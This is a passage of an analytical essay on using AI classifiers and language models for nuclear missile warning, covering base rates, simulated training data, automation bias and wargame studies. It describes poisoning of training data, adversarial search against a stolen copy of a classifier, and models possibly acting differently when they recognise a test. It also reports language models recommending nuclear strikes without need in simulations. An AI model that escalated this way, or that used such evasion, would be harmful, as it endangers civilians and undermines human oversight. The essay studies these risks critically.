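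Rautenbach (2022), in *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control*, notes that extensive launch records exist for older missiles, while newer ones may need simulation. Engineers can check a simulated missile's flight and exhaust against test launches, but they have no data for checking the rest of the scenario, including how many missiles the enemy would fire, from where and in what order. Scenario writers have to base those choices on their opinions about the enemy. If they assume, as Soviet officers did, that any attack would be massive, the classifier will learn that five missiles are not an attack, and the assumption will be much harder to notice than if an officer had stated it. Rautenbach gives a civilian example of the same problem. Amazon abandoned a program for screening job applicants after it learned from the company's past hiring to favour men.

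### How the training works

Engineers collect records of harmless events, such as test launches, satellite launches, glare and sensor faults, and label them "no attack". They then simulate attacks, add the noise and gaps that real sensors would produce, and label the results "attack".

For each record, the network calculates one number for each label. A formula called softmax turns the two numbers into shares that add up to 100 per cent. If the number for "attack" exceeds the other by d, its share is

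1 ÷ (1 + e^−d)

so a difference of 0 gives 50 per cent and a difference of 7 gives 99.9 per cent. The training program compares the shares with the correct label and calculates a penalty, usually minus the logarithm of the share that the correct label received. A 50 per cent share costs 0.7 and a 1 per cent share costs 4.6, so confident mistakes are expensive. The program then adjusts the network slightly to reduce the penalty and repeats this many thousands of times. Engineers hold back some records to test the result.

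If all the attacks in the training data are simulated and all the harmless events are real, a network can score very well by telling simulations from real recordings. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, 2025) points out that simulated radar images have tamer backgrounds than real ones, a difference a network would pick up. A real attack would have a real background, so the network might dismiss it as harmless. Engineers can reduce this risk by inserting simulated missiles into real recordings and by simulating harmless events as well. The network could also mistake a simulation for a real attack. In November 1979 a simulated attack reached NORAD's live display, and a classifier trained on similar simulations would probably have labelled it an attack with high confidence.

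### What a score of 99.9 per cent means

The penalty pushes the score towards the share of attacks among all the training records that look alike. A well-calibrated score of 99.9 per cent therefore means that about 999 in 1,000 such records were attacks in the training mix. If half of that mix consisted of attacks, the score has a 50 per cent base rate built in. To correct it, calculate

real odds = [score ÷ (1 − score)] × [real base-rate odds ÷ training odds]

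If the training data contain equal numbers of attacks and harmless events, the training odds are 1, and the score converted to odds equals the likelihood ratio. A score of 99.9 per cent gives 0.999 ÷ 0.001, or 999, the same ratio as for the sensor in the earlier example. At the illustrative base rate of 2.7 in a million per day, the chance of an attack is then only about 0.27 per cent.

The table applies the correction to other scores. The base rates are the same illustrative assumptions as before.

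| Score after balanced training | Likelihood ratio | Chance of attack, ordinary day | Chance of attack, crisis day (1 in 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 0.0025% | 0.9% |
| 99.9% | 999 | 0.27% | 50% |
| 99.99% | 9,999 | 2.7% | 91% |
| 99.9999% | 999,999 | 73% | 99.9% |

A screen that rounded to whole numbers would show the last three scores as 100 per cent. Anyone buying software that issues confidence scores, as the Defense Innovation Unit wants to do, should ask what mix of examples the developers trained it on and whether they corrected for that mix.

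The base rate also has to match what the program scores. If it scores 20 events a day separately, and an attack would appear as one of them, the base rate per event is 20 times lower than the base rate per day. A score of 99.9 per cent then means a chance of about 0.014 per cent that the event is an attack.

The correction works only if the score was accurate for the training mix. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, note that neural networks are often overconfident even on familiar kinds of data. Developers can adjust for this using the records they held back, but not for extreme scores. Eleven thousand launches can't show which signals a harmless event would produce only once in a million times, so a score of 99.9999 per cent is mostly extrapolation. Arithmetic also can't correct a bad simulation,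 and the 999 in the example comes from comparing real harmless events with attacks that engineers imagined.

### How much accuracy survives outside the simulator

Research on radar images gives some idea of how much accuracy a classifier loses when it is trained on simulated data and then used on real data. The images show military vehicles on the ground, so the results don't transfer directly to missiles, but researchers can check these simulations against real images.

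Rainey and colleagues, who include US Navy and Air Force researchers, trained 50 copies of a network to recognise ten types of vehicle using only simulated images. The copies differed only in their random starting values. On average, they classified 94 per cent of simulated images correctly and 79 per cent of real ones. On real images taken from a steeper angle, the average fell to 54 per cent, and individual copies ranged from 10.5 to 95.6 per cent, although this test had only 114 images and two types of vehicle. The researchers needed real images to find out which copies could cope with the new angle.

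Even the 79 per cent depended on real data. The researchers had added heavy random noise to the simulated training images, and they chose the amount by seeing what worked best on real images. Without the noise, the networks scored between 11 and 26 per cent on real images, where guessing would score about 10. Nobody could choose the amount of noise this way for a nuclear attack.

The choice of simulator matters too. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (Camus, Houssay and colleagues, 2025) used two simulators that simplify radar physics in different ways, both working from the same 3D models of vehicles. Networks trained on one simulator's images correctly identified 80.6 per cent of real images, those trained on the other's identified 86.4 per cent, and those trained on both identified 87.9 per cent. Without real images to test on, the researchers could not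 have known which simulator was better or how many errors the networks would make.

Higher published figures need some caution. Camus and colleagues say that other researchers reached almost 95 per cent accuracy on a popular dataset, but that this fell to 66 per cent in a slightly less favourable test. The dataset's creators had worked hard to match simulated images to real ones. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) describes such a close match as unlikely in real operations.

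Better training data can help a lot. In *Detecting radar targets swarms in range profiles* (2026), a network trained on a basic dataset did worse than the standard radar method, which searches echoes for the shape of the transmitted pulse. After the researchers added empty recordings and other varied examples, the network clearly did better, while keeping false alarms to at most one in 1,000. It still struggled with faint, distorted echoes.

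Physical models can also help by checking a classifier's detections. *Fully Automatic Trace Gas Plume Detection* (2026) describes a system in which a trained network picks out possible gas plumes in satellite data and a physical model then checks each one. The combination far outperformed the network alone and found 157 methane releases missing from the earlier record of two years of data. A missile-warning system could similarly check whether a bright spot moves and fades like a rocket. This would probably work well, since a missile's flight is easier to simulate than a tank's radar reflections. It wouldn't help anyone predict how an enemy would choose to attack.

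### Confidence about unfamiliar events

The steeper viewing angle is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system was trained or tested on and those it encounters in use. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, distinguish familiar kinds of things that look different from kinds that the program has no label for. A known missile with a hotter exhaust would be an example of the first, and the moon over Greenland in 1960 an example of the second. A program with labels only for missiles, aircraft and aurora has to classify the moon as one of the three.

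It may do so with great confidence. Hein and colleagues proved that, for a very common type of neural network, almost any input can be moved far enough from the training data to bring the network's confidence as close to 100 per cent as one likes. Such a network divides the possible inputs into regions and applies a simple linear formula within each. The outermost regions go on forever, so as an input moves outward through one of them, for example because a flash gets brighter, the difference between the numbers for each label keeps growing. A difference of 7 already means 99.9 per cent confidence.

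This proof doesn't directly apply to real sensors, because their readings have a maximum. Hein and colleagues say the same about images. They also reduced the problem by training networks to be unsure about random noise. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding one extra label, which becomes the most likely one far from the training data, prevents unlimited confidence in the others. But an input that is only moderately unusual can still fool the network.

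### Detecting the unfamiliar

Engineers can add a detector that flags unfamiliar inputs so that a person or another sensor can check them. Some detectors flag an input when the classifier gives no label a high probability. Others flag it when the network's internal representation of the input is far from those of the training examples. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the best possible detector would use a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable an input is among unfamiliar cases with how probable it is among familiar ones. To calculate that ratio for missile warning, engineers would need to know in advance what kinds of unfamiliar inputs could occur and how probable each one is.

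Li and colleagues think both kinds of detector test for the wrong thing, because a network learns only what it needs to separate its own labels. They trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A distance-based detector scored 0.537 for the area under the ROC curve, where guessing gives 0.5, because the network had never needed to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat. A network trained to separate missiles from sunlight might likewise not learn what distinguishes a missile from a research rocket.

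Rainey and colleagues tested a distance-based detector on four of their networks. The ranges show the lowest and highest results.

| Images | Flagged as unfamiliar | Correctly classified |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, without the added noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real, from similar angles | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real, from a steeper angle | 82–96% | 26–81% |
| Photographs of objects, and random noise | 100% | No correct label exists |

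The detector flagged all the absurd images, but it flagged the easy simulated images more often than the harder real ones. Rainey and colleagues conclude that the detector is a poor guide to whether the classifier is working. That is fair for comparing whole sets of images, but the flags did carry some information about individual images. Among the real images from similar angles, the weakest of the four networks correctly classified 52 per cent of those the detector flagged and 76 per cent of those it passed.

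Frequent flags would also be a burden. If a detector flagged a fifth of 20,000 infrared events over two years (an assumed number), operators would have five or six to check every day. More fundamentally, a nuclear attack would also be unlike anything in the real records. Operators might dismiss the attack if they took a flag as a sign of faulty data, but taking flags as a sign of danger would have led them to be alarmed by the moon.

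### An enemy who knows the program

An enemy can deliberately search for inputs that a classifier gets wrong. Training a network on deceptive examples helps somewhat, but in 2019 Horowitz and colleagues knew of no full solution.

Detectors of unfamiliar inputs are vulnerable too. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compares several under deliberate attack, each set to identify 95 per cent of one group of images correctly. Methods based on the classifier's confidence, including the one Hein and colleagues proposed, misidentified on average more than 60 per cent of the other group in one test and more than 80 per cent in another. The paper's own method did considerably better, so defences are improving.

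In such experiments, researchers can alter the image directly. An enemy would have to break into the warning system to do that, which is possible. *No one can hear you screen* (Combs, 2026) quotes the head of US Space Command as saying that adversaries prefer cyber attacks because they are easier, cheaper and harder to trace. Without breaking in, an enemy could still control some of what the sensors detect, for example by using decoys or disguising the start of an attack as a test.

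Horowitz and colleagues also warn of "data poisoning", in which someone manipulates the training data so that the program learns the wrong thing. In missile warning, this might not require hacking, because many of the harmless examples are the enemy's own launches. A country that regularly fired salvos from submarines during exercises would add examples labelled "no attack", and a real salvo would then get a lower score. Officers can be misled in the same way, but an enemy with a stolen copy of the program can also test attacks in private until it finds one that the program scores as harmless. Using both infrared and radar sensors makes this harder, because the disguise must work on both and produce consistent readings.

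### Which past alarms a classifier would have helped with

There is still a good case for classifiers, because most of the evidence that resolved past false alarms was about how sensors and harmless objects behave, and a program can learn much of that from real data.

Combining many sensors would have helped most. In the alarms of October and November 1979 and June 1980, software that combined all the sensor data could have shown within seconds that the rest of the data did not support the warning. Fixed rules would have been enough for that, but a trained program could also learn from thousands of real events how often two sensors go wrong together. In the earlier example, the chance of attack after two alarms was either 73 per cent or 2.7 per cent depending on that rate, which officers could only guess.

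Monitoring the equipment would have helped detect the faulty chip of 1980. NORAD's test messages normally contained only zeros, so a program that had learned this pattern would have flagged the first wrong digit even if nobody had foreseen the fault. If it had done so on 28 May, engineers would have had six days to find the cause before the alarm of 3 June. The program would also have flagged a real attack message, so it would have needed the sensor data to distinguish a fault from an attack.

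Consistency helps prevent a different kind of mistake, the kind people make under stress. A program on the Vincennes would have calculated the airliner's climb from the altitude readings the same way no matter how frightened the crew were. But it might also have been consistently wrong about the military identification code.

Speed would have made less difference in the Kurile and Norwegian cases, because a faster computer could have shortened the calculation but not the flight that officers had to watch. Speed matters a great deal when hundreds of missiles are in the air. A Space Force general said that in the April 2024 attack the warning system had delays and "wasn't good enough", according to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Force, Air Force leaders discuss Missile Defense Strategy*.

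The moon in 1960 and the sunlight in 1983 are the hardest cases for a classifier. Both warning systems were new, so a classifier trained on their records beforehand would probably have had no similar example to learn from. It might well have given the false alarm as high a confidence rating as Oko's computer did. Engineers could have trained a classifier to recognise either cause after the event.

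## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In principle, a language model could have taken into account that Khrushchev was visiting New York in 1960, or that five missiles made an odd attack in 1983, without anyone programming it to. Since 2024 researchers have tested such models in simulated nuclear crises, often with alarming results. In one set of 21 games, 20 reached the level of tactical nuclear strikes. But nearly all this research tests what a model would do once given the facts, so it is much weaker evidence on whether a model could tell a real attack from a false alarm.

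### Early games and a comparison with experts

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published one of the first studies of language models in simulated crises in 2024. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes how, in each game, a single model controlled eight countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models escalated early, and none calmed the situation over the course of a game. GPT-4-Base was the worst, and was the only one whose developers had not trained it further by rewarding the answers that human raters preferred.

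*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) is more relevant here because it compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) write in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" than the experts' and shift when the scenario changes. Payne (2026) summarises the same result in *AI Arms and Influence* as "significantly more aggressive", leaving out the "can be".

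Even the stronger version would not show that the experts judged better. Nobody knows the right move in an invented war, so the models may have been reckless or the experts too timid. The game also had no nuclear options, and it compared decisions about how to act, which come after threat assessment.

### Payne's 21 games

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 329 turns. One country had more nuclear weapons and the other a larger army, loosely like the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

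On each turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an action and privately chose its actual one, which could be different. Both sides moved at once. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population, and eight were concessions. The models saw a description of each option but not the number Payne used to score it.

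At least one side signalled with nuclear weapons in every game, for example by announcing that their use was under consideration. The 95 per cent in the headline *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) is the share of games in which both sides did so. The share of games that reached the level Payne calls tactical nuclear use was also 95 per cent, and the one exception was a 40-turn game that GPT-5.2 played against itself. That level covers every move above a certain score, including two that only threaten an attack on cities, so actual use may have been somewhat rarer.

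No model chose a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest move any of them made, returning all forces to their starting positions, accounted for about 7 per cent of choices.

GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, and its win rate rose from zero to 75 per cent. Payne concludes that a model that seems restrained in one setting may be dangerous in another. He acknowledges that the deadline games also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

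Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* noted that the study had not been peer reviewed. Twenty-one games is a small sample, as Payne says, and newer models have since replaced the ones he tested.

### Where the escalation came from

Some of the escalation came from Payne's software. Whenever a model made a nuclear move, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with a more extreme one, to represent an accident. Three moves in the tournament reached all-out nuclear war, and two of them were such accidents. A post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that Payne's totals count these accidents as the models' own behaviour. Payne explains in the text that GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war, but his table still shows it doing so in 14 per cent of its games. In one of the two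 accidents, GPT-5.2 had ordered several tactical nuclear strikes, which the program replaced with all-out war.

The roles may have contributed too. The profile of one country's leader described him as unpredictable, with a decision style of "intuitive with bravado". Gemini later described its own style in exactly those words and called its unpredictability a tool. Payne treats such remarks as signs of a strategic personality, but Gemini was at least partly repeating the profile it had been given.

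Payne anticipates this objection and replies that every model played both leaders, and that the differences between the models persisted whichever side they played. This is good evidence that the roles don't explain why Gemini behaved differently from GPT-5.2, but it doesn't show how much the roles, rules and scenarios raised escalation for all three models.

The rules rewarded escalation. The side that made the more extreme move generally gained territory, a large enough lead won the game, and neither side gained anything by keeping the peace. Payne suggests that training may have made the models unable to give in, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. They may also have avoided backing down because it lost territory.

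In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, attribute escalation to the goals that a game sets. They simulated a border crisis between two nuclear-armed countries in which AI players set their own aims and described their moves freely instead of picking from a list. The players avoided war, and avoided it again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The AI players used nuclear weapons only after the researchers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

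League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they say they can't separate the effects of the goals and the free-form moves. They propose a few hundred runs with a single model to separate them, which seems well worth doing before anyone draws conclusions about how warlike language models are.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, look for an explanation in the training texts instead. Strategists have written a great deal about threats and resolve, and much less about how to accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed. This explanation is plausible but hard for anyone outside the companies that train the models to test. If it is right, a model used for threat assessment might also take public threats at face value and overestimate the likelihood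 of an attack.

### Five answers to the same question

Jensen and colleagues replaced long games with single questions. Two experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about crises that could escalate. In the crisis scenarios, a model had to recommend one of five responses: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. By changing which country the model advised and adding sentences that raised the pressure, the researchers turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts. They gave each of eight models every prompt five times, reordering the options each time, and collected about 380,000 answers.

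The models appeared less aggressive here than in Payne's games. They recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of answers to the crisis scenarios. The share of answers recommending either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. The different format probably explains much of the gap, because these models answered single questions, without first losing territory over ten turns as they could in Payne's games.

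All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts, which is the more worrying result for anyone who wants a reliable judge. On 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. For DeepSeek, the figure was 42 per cent.

A fairly consistent model could still produce the 43 per cent figure for agreement across all five runs. If a model gave its usual answer 85 per cent of the time on every prompt, all five runs would agree on only 44 per cent of prompts (0.85 to the fifth power). At least four runs would agree on about 84 per cent of prompts, but the actual figure was 67 per cent. The models seem to have been steady on many prompts and close to guessing on others.

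The researchers also set the temperature, which controls how random the models' wording is, fairly high. Lowering it should make answers more repeatable. Running the same prompt many times and counting the answers also helps. A commander can't do that with an officer, who will remember his first answer. However, repetition removes only random error, not bias. League and Dawson compare a biased model to a butcher's scale with a thumb on it, which gives the same wrong weight every time.

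A language model at this setting lacks the consistency that was the formulas' main advantage over experts. It might still be more consistent than people, but nobody asked people these questions. Jensen and colleagues recommend a comparison with experts for future work, and explain that a useful one would need a wide range of experts because they can disagree so sharply. To compare consistency fairly, researchers would also have to ask the same experts the same questions again after they had forgotten their answers.

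### How a sentence changes the answer

The country a model was advising also affected its answer. On average, the models in Jensen and colleagues' study chose a nuclear option 31 per cent of the time for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. The difference isn't necessarily bias, since countries have different nuclear doctrines, and an assessor of warnings should also consider which country appears to be attacking.

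An answer that depends on the language of the prompt is harder to defend. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested nine models on a scenario in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, running each version 30 times. Some models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear strikes, so Touchent turned the scenario into a board game about a resource called "oranium". The model advised a country that could destroy a rival without nuclear weapons and face no risk of retaliation. In one version, the country's lead was already so large that it would win anyway.

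In that version, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a nuclear launch in 40 per cent of English runs and none of the Japanese ones. Gemini Pro 3.1's rate fell from 53 per cent in English to 13 per cent in Japanese. Language made little difference to how often several other models recommended a launch. GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 launched in every English run, although they didn't need to.

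Touchent then tested whether the language of the prompt or the language of the reasoning was responsible. With the original English prompt, Claude Sonnet had a launch rate of 40 per cent. Adding an instruction to reason in Japanese produced a rate of 37 per cent, while adding one to reason in English produced 93 per cent. The language of the reasoning therefore had the larger effect, but merely telling the model to write its analysis in English, which it would presumably have done anyway, more than doubled the rate.

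The prompt told the models that their leaders expected them to win, and it never mentioned civilians. A person playing a board game under those conditions might well launch too. Touchent had no human players for comparison, claims only to measure differences between languages, and does not say which launch rate would be correct.

The wording of a prompt can also lower escalation. Elbaum and Panter repeated part of Rivera's game with Mistral-7B, a small model they chose because it had little safety training. They scored each move, with negative numbers for peaceful moves and 60 for a nuclear attack. Asking the model to think about ways to de-escalate before it acted cut the average score by 57 per cent. Asking it to balance its aims against the risks cut the score by 28 per cent, and giving it a short summary of research on escalation cut it by only 8 per cent. Lowering the model's temperature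 setting almost to zero cut the score by 48 per cent.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They tested one small model and ran each version ten times, which is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion, as they partly acknowledge. But they show that some of the alarming results depended on settings that any user could change.

The table lists some of the largest changes.

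| Change | Model | Measure | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games with a deadline | GPT-5.2 | Games in which it reached the tactical nuclear level | 17% | 100% | Payne |
| Advising North Korea instead of the United States | Average of eight | Nuclear threat or use | 10% | 31% | Jensen and colleagues |
| Japanese prompt instead of English | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Launch when already winning | 40% | 0% | Touchent |
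| Instruction to reason in English | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Launch when already winning | 40% | 93% | Touchent |
| Instruction to consider de-escalation | Mistral-7B | Average escalation score | 6.37 | 2.76 | Elbaum and Panter |

Some changes of wording had smaller effects. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and suggesting a nuclear strike, five of the eight models showed no significant change. The largest increase, for DeepSeek, was about eight percentage points.

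### Choosing a response without judging the warning

These experiments mostly measure how readily a model recommends force, not whether it can recognise a real attack.

Suppose two models each recommend a nuclear response in 20 of 100 scenarios, and a real attack is under way in 20 of the 100. One model picks exactly those 20, while the other picks 20 at random and gets about four right. A study that reports only the rate of nuclear recommendations would show identical results for both, even though the first model has perfect discrimination and the second has none.

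The same problem limits the work on reducing escalation. An instruction to think about de-escalation probably works like a higher threshold, which could reduce false alarms and increase misses without improving the model's judgement. Elbaum and Panter used only a scenario with a neutral start, and they point out that their scoring doesn't show whether the countries achieved their other aims. Their study therefore can't show whether the model that escalated less would also be too restrained when a stronger response was needed.

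One scenario in Payne's games resembles a test of threat assessment. The briefing says that intelligence agencies have "high confidence" that the opponent is about to launch a massive nuclear strike, and that the side that strikes first will probably survive. Payne gives only one version of this text, so both sides presumably received it. If so, each was warned of an attack that the other had not yet decided to make. A good assessor would have asked how the agencies knew, but none of the 30 moves allowed that.

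In one of these games, Claude did question the briefing, writing that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for an attack, and it chose to de-escalate. In the same scenario against another opponent, Gemini chose all-out nuclear war by the fourth turn. Two examples can't establish how well either model would judge a warning, but they show that a model can question its briefing but won't necessarily do so.

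Accidental escalations happened in 86 per cent of the simulated games. Only the side that had the accident knew about it, so its opponent had to judge whether a sudden escalation was deliberate. Payne reports that the models could not tell accidents from deliberate moves. However, they had little evidence beyond the other side's record and statements, whereas an officer assessing a missile warning can at least check a second sensor.

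Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their questions left out the option of asking for more information. This is a serious omission for studying warnings, because officers resolved the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 mainly by checking other sensors. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of the crisis questions, the models chose it 19 per cent of the time. Across all the topics in the study, most of the alternatives the models suggested were close to one of the original options, often with conditions attached.

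So these studies can't settle whether a language model would assess warnings well, though the experiment that put people and language models in Petrov's position comes closer. But the sensitivity to wording probably carries over to an actual crisis. A real missile warning would come with a deadline of minutes and a threat to national survival, and similar details changed the advice of at least some models a good deal. Such details might also change a model's estimate of whether the warning was real, though these studies didn't test that. Models that recognise they are in a test could also behave differently in a real crisis.

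### Predicting an opponent's next move

Forecasting is closer to threat assessment than advising is, because a forecast turns out to be right or wrong. Payne's models made about 650 forecasts of their opponents' next moves. He measured the errors on his escalation scale, where all-out nuclear war scores 1,000.

| Model | Average error | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 6% |
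| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 8% |

GPT-5.2 was more accurate than Gemini on average, but it more often badly underestimated what was coming. A ranking by average error would have hidden these large underestimates, which matter most for a warning system because they are the closest thing in these games to a missed attack.

Some of the worst forecasts came after a model had repeatedly threatened more than it did. In one game, GPT-5.2 did this for 18 turns. Gemini concluded that GPT-5.2 was bluffing and predicted an all-out conventional attack on the next turn, but GPT-5.2 ordered nuclear strikes. In another game, Gemini wrote that its opponent's habit of making empty threats might hide a real strike, then predicted only a nuclear threat. An officer who has seen hundreds of false alarms might make the same mistake. But no people made forecasts in these games, so the results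 can't show whether humans or models would have done better.

### Why ordinary forecasting skill may not be enough

Researchers can also compare AI systems with human forecasters on real questions, such as who will win an election or whether a ceasefire will last until the end of the month. The answers arrive quickly, and a few hundred questions may be enough to show which forecaster is better. But even a clear win for either side would be weak evidence about which is more reliable for nuclear warning, partly because of how forecasts are scored.

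A common measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If one forecaster puts the chance of a nuclear attack this year at 1 per cent, another puts it at 0.01 per cent, and there is no attack, the first scores 0.0001 and the second almost zero. Saying 60 per cent instead of 61 on a question whose answer turns out to be yes adds about 0.008 to the score, roughly 80 times the gap between the two nuclear forecasts. A forecaster could therefore be wrong about the chance of nuclear attack by a factor of 100 and still easily win a forecasting competition.

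Yet in the earlier example with two independent alarms, that factor of 100 made the difference between a 21 per cent and a 96 per cent chance of attack.

Rounding small probabilities up could do even more damage. If a language model never gave any event a probability below 1 per cent, its score on ordinary questions would hardly change. But if it applied that minimum to the chance of an attack today, its starting estimate would be about 3,650 times the illustrative figure of 2.7 in a million. A single alarm with a likelihood ratio of 999 would then raise its estimate to 91 per cent, when the correct answer in that example is 0.27 per cent.

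A logarithmic score, like the penalty used to train classifiers, penalizes errors about rare events more heavily, but it still barely separates forecasters after a year in which nothing happens. The forecaster who said 1 per cent would score only about 0.01 worse than the one who said 0.01 per cent, which is less than the penalty for that single percentage point on the ordinary question.

Forecasters could practise on other rare events, but checking whether events they call one-in-a-thousand happen that often would take thousands of questions, and forecasting competitions tend to prefer questions whose answers are in doubt. Even good calibration on rare floods or bank failures might not carry over to nuclear attack, because an attacker, unlike a flood, can try to deceive forecasters and can choose a moment they consider unlikely.

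Forecasters also have better information and get more feedback on ordinary questions. They can often start from opinion polls, market prices or the outcomes of similar events, and can learn from their mistakes within weeks. A model with internet access may do well partly by finding other people's forecasts. Someone judging a missile warning has only minutes, much of the evidence is secret, and there are no previous attacks to learn from.

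Testing a model on past crises avoids the wait for new ones, but the model may remember what happened. League and Dawson saw this in a set of Napoleonic wargames, where the AI playing France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what had happened earlier in the game. A model that did the same might correctly dismiss the 1983 alarm by recalling that it was false, and still misjudge a new alarm.

Ordinary forecasting is still useful as a minimum test. Some forecasting questions resemble the work of a warning centre, such as whether North Korea will test a long-range missile this month or whether troops on a border will move. A model that did badly on those would be a poor choice for estimating how likely an attack is before any alarm has sounded. Doing well would show that a model can use political context, which the older warning computers couldn't do at all.

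## When a person relies on a machine's assessment

A language model that weighed political context well would probably still report to an officer, as American warning software already does, rather than replace one. In The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal*, an Air Force general promises that a human, the president, will always decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. When a person judges a warning with a machine's assessment, the error rate that matters is the one for the two together. Testing each alone won't reveal it, because people judge differently once a machine has given them an answer.

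### How a better machine can let more false alarms through

Suppose, as an illustration, that a machine raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of harmless cases and the operator accepts 10 per cent of those alarms. The operator then accepts a false alarm in 0.10 per cent of harmless cases. A better machine replaces it and raises a false alarm in only 0.5 per cent of harmless cases. The operator rarely sees the new machine make a mistake, comes to trust it and accepts 40 per cent of its false alarms, which is 0.20 per cent of harmless cases. The operator now accepts twice as many false alarms as before, even though the machine raises half as many. The new machine would have reduced the number accepted only if the operator had accepted fewer than 20 per cent of its false alarms.

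A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), found that people made more automation bias errors with machines that were always highly accurate than with machines whose accuracy varied. This is some evidence for the direction of the change in the example, though a jump from 10 to 40 per cent may be too large.

Trust also has a benefit, because the operator will reject fewer real warnings. The table adds some equally invented figures for real attacks.

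| | Old machine | Better machine |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless cases in which the machine raises an alarm | 1% | 0.5% |
| Share of those alarms the operator accepts | 10% | 40% |
| **False alarms from the pair** | **0.10%** | **0.20%** |
| Real attacks the machine reports | 99% | 99% |
| Share of those reports the operator accepts | 60% | 95% |
| **Attacks the pair misses** | **41%** | **6%** |

If a false alarm is ten times as bad as a miss, the more trusting operator does better only when more than about 3 per cent of cases are real attacks. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.3 per cent. Both figures are higher than the 1 in 1,000 assumed earlier for a day of crisis, so under these assumptions the extra trust does more harm than good.

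An operator can also trust a machine too much when it gives no alert. Researchers call acting on a machine's wrong advice an error of commission, and failing to act because the machine gave no alert an error of omission. Horowitz and colleagues describe flight simulator experiments in which people with a very good but imperfect automated aid made both kinds of error. In nuclear warning, an error of omission would be a missed attack. An operator might see the software correctly report no attack every day for 20 years, and so get used to believing it when it reports nothing.

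Adding a person also does not guarantee that the pair will beat the machine alone. Suppose the machine judges 900 of 1,000 events correctly, the person judges 800 correctly, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 260 events, and the machine will be right on 180 of those. A person who always defers to the machine will get 900 events right, while one who settles each disagreement by tossing a coin will get 850. To beat the machine, the person has to choose correctly in more than 69 per cent of the disagreements, which requires some idea of when the machine is likely to be wrong.

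### An experiment modelled on Petrov's alarm

*AI-nuclear integration*, Tao's summary of an undergraduate thesis, describes an experiment that put 113 people in a position like Petrov's. Each participant read descriptions of five fictional crises between the United States and North Korea. Each crisis came with 25 warning indicators, and participants had one minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance that North Korea would launch a nuclear attack and to decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

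One group saw only the indicators. Everyone else also saw a risk assessment, manipulated by Tao, that supposedly came from a language model trained on military data. The AI was reliable in all four practice crises for some of these participants, but for the others it failed once, giving an unreasonably high risk for a crisis that looked fairly safe. In the fifth crisis, the indicators did not suggest a high risk, but the AI put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67 per cent and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

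Among the people whose AI had been reliable, 31.4 per cent launched, compared with 8.8 per cent of those with no AI and 9.1 per cent of those who had seen the AI fail. If nobody dropped out, these percentages must represent 11 of 35 people, 3 of 34 and 4 of 44. With such small groups, a reliable AI could plausibly have raised the launch rate by anywhere from about 4 to 41 percentage points.

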